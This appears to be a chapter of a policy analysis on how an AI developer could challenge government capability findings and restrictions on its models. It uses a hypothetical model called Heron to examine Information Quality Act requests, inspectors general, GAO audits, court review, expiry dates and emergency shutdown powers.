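### Formal requests under the Information Quality Act

The Information Quality Act of 2000 requires federal agencies to have a procedure for correcting information they give the public. Under NIST's procedure, anyone who uses, benefits from or is harmed by the information can ask for a correction. Heron's maker could apply, and so could a rival or a hospital that had relied on the score.

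An applicant who asks NIST to correct information must identify it and prove that it breaches the quality guidelines. NIST sends the request to the head of the division responsible for the information and aims to reply within 60 days. It may not take more than 120 days without the applicant's agreement. The applicant then has 30 days to appeal to a senior NIST official, who usually decides within another 60 days. Nobody involved in the original decision may take part in the appeal, and neither stage includes a hearing.

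Asking an agency for a correction may achieve little, as a recent case shows. In May 2025, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asked NIST to correct one number in a report on encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. He said the number overstated the computing work that one method required by a factor of about four. NIST (2025) refused in August, replying that it had copied the figure accurately from a public source, that other benchmarks could reasonably differ, and that a better figure would not have changed its conclusions. Bernstein appealed five days later. NIST rejected the appeal on 22 January 2026 and attributed the delay to a 43-day government shutdown. The process took 260 days, which is longer than the gap between many successive AI models.

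NIST also argued that the procedure did not apply, because it treats its internal reports as "fundamental research communication", which the guidelines exclude. It could perhaps make the same argument about a CAISI assessment. The guidelines also exclude press releases announcing information that NIST has published elsewhere, so they probably would not cover the 2025 DeepSeek announcement's quote from Howard Lutnick that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

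They also exclude information that agencies share only with each other. If CAISI sent Heron's score to the Commerce Secretary and never published it, nobody could use the procedure to correct it, whether or not the score was classified. A company may therefore be unable to challenge the finding that harms it most.

NIST's guidelines set stricter standards for "influential" scientific information, including peer review before publication. Information is influential if it is a principal basis for a federal decision. NIST (2019) stated that it did not believe it produced any such information, and in its current guidelines it does not expect to, because it is not a regulator. That assumption is doubtful for CAISI. If the Commerce Department would not have restricted Heron without CAISI's score, the score was influential, even if CAISI did not sign the order.

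Other agencies have also struggled to reply on time. The group White Coat Waste asked for a correction in January 2026, and 120 days later HHS (2026), the federal health department, wrote that it was still reviewing the request. Applicants have little chance of enforcing the deadlines in court. The Department of Education (2023) states that its version of the guidelines creates no right to sue, and in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the act itself creates no legal right to accurate information.

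### Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

The Commerce Department's inspector general investigates waste, abuse and poor management inside the department, and can examine both CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security. This makes the office better suited to investigating misuse of findings than a procedure limited to published information. Investigators with security clearances could compare what CAISI reported with what officials later claimed it had found.

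Anyone can complain to inspectors general, but they choose what to investigate, and a full audit often takes a year or more. They can recommend a change but cannot lift a restriction. They are also less independent than they appear. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the required notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

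The GAO answers to Congress, so the president cannot stop its work by dismissing a Commerce Department official. It can examine several agencies at once, which would be useful if the National Security Agency had checked CAISI's finding. Members of Congress, not companies, usually request its audits. An agency has 180 days to tell Congress how it has responded to the GAO's recommendations.

Companies can go to the GAO directly about government contracts. If a federal buyer misunderstood CAISI's score and rejected Heron because of it, Heron's maker could file a bid protest, usually within ten days of learning the reason. The GAO must decide within 100 days.

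### Expiry dates

The remedies above require somebody to notice an error and complain. An expiry date forces officials to reconsider a restriction even if nobody does. Congress could provide that a restriction based on a test ends after a fixed period, or when the developer substantially changes the model or its safeguards, unless officials renew it. This would also work for classified findings, because the developer would not have to see the evidence to benefit from the expiry date.

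Renewals risk becoming automatic. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. The law should require a new test before any renewal to prevent this.

Another test of 50 tasks would carry the same risk of error as the first. A sensible compromise is to allow a quick decision based on a small test but require a much larger test to renew it.

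The table compares the remedies outside the courts.

| Remedy | Who can start it | Likely time | Classified findings? | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a draft | Developer | Days or weeks | Only if the developer has cleared staff | Measurement and interpretation |
| Replication | Anyone with the model and method | Days to months | Only in a cleared laboratory | Measurement |
| Information Quality Act request | Anyone affected by published information | 2–4 months, plus any appeal | No | Measurement and interpretation |
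| Inspector general | Anyone may complain; the inspector general decides | Often a year or more | Yes | Misuse |
| GAO audit | Usually Congress | Often a year or more | Yes, with cleared staff | Misuse |
| Expiry date | Nobody; it is automatic | Fixed in advance | Yes | All three |

### Why a court may refuse to review a finding

Heron's maker might prefer to ask a judge to throw out CAISI's report, but under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can generally review only "final agency action". The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that a final action must complete the agency's decision-making, so a draft does not qualify. It must also determine rights or obligations, or have legal consequences.

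CAISI's final report would meet the first condition but probably not the second. *Joshi v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2015) concerned a plane crash that killed the pilot, Georgina Joshi, and four passengers. The Board concluded that the pilot's actions had probably caused the crash. Engineers hired by her father blamed another aircraft, but the Board found their methods flawed and refused to change its report. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed her father's case without deciding who was right. It held that harm to reputation and finances was a practical consequence of the report, not a legal one.

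The Seventh Circuit reached the same outcome in *Helicopters, Inc. v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2015). A company whose helicopter had crashed asked the Board to withdraw a factual report and correct it before naming a probable cause. The Board refused, and the court held that it could not review the Board's reports.

A report can qualify for review if another agency's legal position depends on it. In *Bennett*, ranchers and irrigation districts objected to a wildlife agency's opinion that a federal water project threatened two species of fish. The opinion was officially advice to the agency running the project, but it set conditions under which that agency could lawfully harm the fish, so the Supreme Court allowed the challenge. In *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries* (2011), an appeals court let pesticide makers challenge a similar opinion before the Environmental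 Protection Agency had acted on it.

If a federal rule required a licence for every model that CAISI scored above 55%, Heron's maker could argue that the score had legal consequences. It would have a much weaker case if the Commerce Secretary had merely read the score before making a decision.

The Joshi family lost partly because the law bars the use of accident reports in damages suits. If Congress similarly restricted the use of CAISI's findings, it could protect companies from some consequences but make it harder for them to challenge the findings in court.

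Voluntary requests are hard to challenge too. In a 2003 case that the D.C. Circuit discussed in *Joshi*, a consumer safety agency told a manufacturer that it intended to find the company's fire sprinklers hazardous and asked for voluntary corrective action. The company had to choose between complying and risking a formal case, but the court held that the agency had not yet taken final action. A judge might reach the same conclusion about the White House's request that OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6, unless OpenAI could show unconstitutional coercion.

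*Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act* (Hylas, 2017) criticises the second *Bennett* condition for effectively preventing courts from reviewing non-binding rules before an agency enforces them. The criticism has some force for AI testing, because a company may lose customers over an unfavourable score long before it faces any enforcement. But if every such score could lead to a lawsuit, CAISI would have a strong reason to publish less.

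### Challenging the restriction instead

A company usually has a better chance if it challenges the agency that restricted its model. An order to stop selling Heron plainly affects its maker's legal rights. In an ordinary case, the agency would have to show a rational connection between its evidence and its decision. The company could argue that 30 successes in 50 attempts did not show a true rate above 55%, or that testing the model without safeguards gave little evidence about the product on sale.

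The Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review and from its usual requirement to consult the public on new rules. A judge therefore could not apply the ordinary test of whether the government had weighed the evidence sensibly. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets people appeal many of its decisions to an under secretary, normally within 45 days, but a decision stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it.

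Two kinds of legal argument probably remain, one of which is that officials went beyond the powers Congress gave them. Before the June restrictions, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the administration lacked authority to make the vetting of frontier models compulsory. That argument helps a company more if officials demand a general review of new models than if they cite a specific export law. To succeed, a company would have to show that the law did not cover its model or the restriction, and courts are often reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security.

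The other argument is constitutional. Bernstein, the cryptographer who asked NIST for a correction in 2025, sued in the 1990s over a requirement to get an export licence before publishing encryption software. A district court agreed that the requirement violated his freedom of speech, but the litigation produced no binding precedent. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also expect that a licensing system with proper procedures could survive a challenge. If they are right, Heron's maker would have a stronger claim against a ban on publishing research than against a limit on access to the finished model.

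Most lawsuits also last much longer than the controls on Anthropic, which lasted 18 days. A judge can suspend a restriction quickly with a preliminary injunction, but only if the company shows that it is likely to win. Once the government lifts a restriction, a court may dismiss the case as moot. Courts make an exception for brief restrictions that the same company can reasonably expect to face again, which might help a developer that releases new models every few months.

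### Disclosure, judicial review and congressional override

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write rules for restricting AI models. It accepts that the president may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, but the government would have to disclose what it had done, companies could go to court, and Congress might be able to override the decision. These protections would apply "regardless of the authority used", so officials could not avoid them by using export law.

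Disclosure would help a company see which error to challenge. If the Commerce Department said it had restricted Heron because of CAISI's score, the company could ask for a retest. If the department cited the score as proof of something CAISI had not measured, the company could challenge that reasoning in court.

Judicial review would close the largest gap in the present system, but judges would need a legal standard to apply. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that the AI industry has no clear, public standard for what makes a model safe or dangerous. Congress could require substantial evidence of a specified danger and let CAISI choose the tests. Without such a standard, judges would probably defer to officials in most cases.

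Congressional override is the weakest of the proposals. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions by a vote of one chamber and has to pass a law, which the president can veto. Congress would therefore usually need two-thirds majorities to overturn a restriction that the president supported. In 2019, both chambers voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House could not override the veto. Congress would have more control if long restrictions expired unless it voted to extend them, though it might then fail to extend a necessary one.

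### Acting quickly on a real danger

Each of these protections takes time, and a capable model could do serious damage before they were complete. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, addresses this risk. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

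The need for speed is a good reason to let officials act before a hearing, but a hearing should still follow. In the United States, for example, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent and must then apply to a special court within seven days. That court examines classified evidence, so outside review is possible even when the evidence is secret.

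A similar rule for AI could let the Commerce Department restrict Heron immediately, provided it gave the maker written reasons within two days and got a judge's approval within a week. A judge with access to the classified evidence could decide whether the danger was serious enough to justify keeping the restriction until a larger test was done. This would be a lower standard than proof that the finding was right, which nobody could provide so soon. If the judge found the restriction unjustified, the company would lose at most a week's sales.

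How much caution is reasonable before that hearing depends partly on whether the company can withdraw the model. If Heron runs only on the company's computers, the company can switch it off when stronger evidence arrives, although criminals may use it in the meantime. If the company is about to publish Heron's weights, officials have only one chance to stop the release. A brief restriction on weaker evidence is then easier to justify, because a mistaken release can't be undone and the company would lose only some time if the restriction proved unnecessary.
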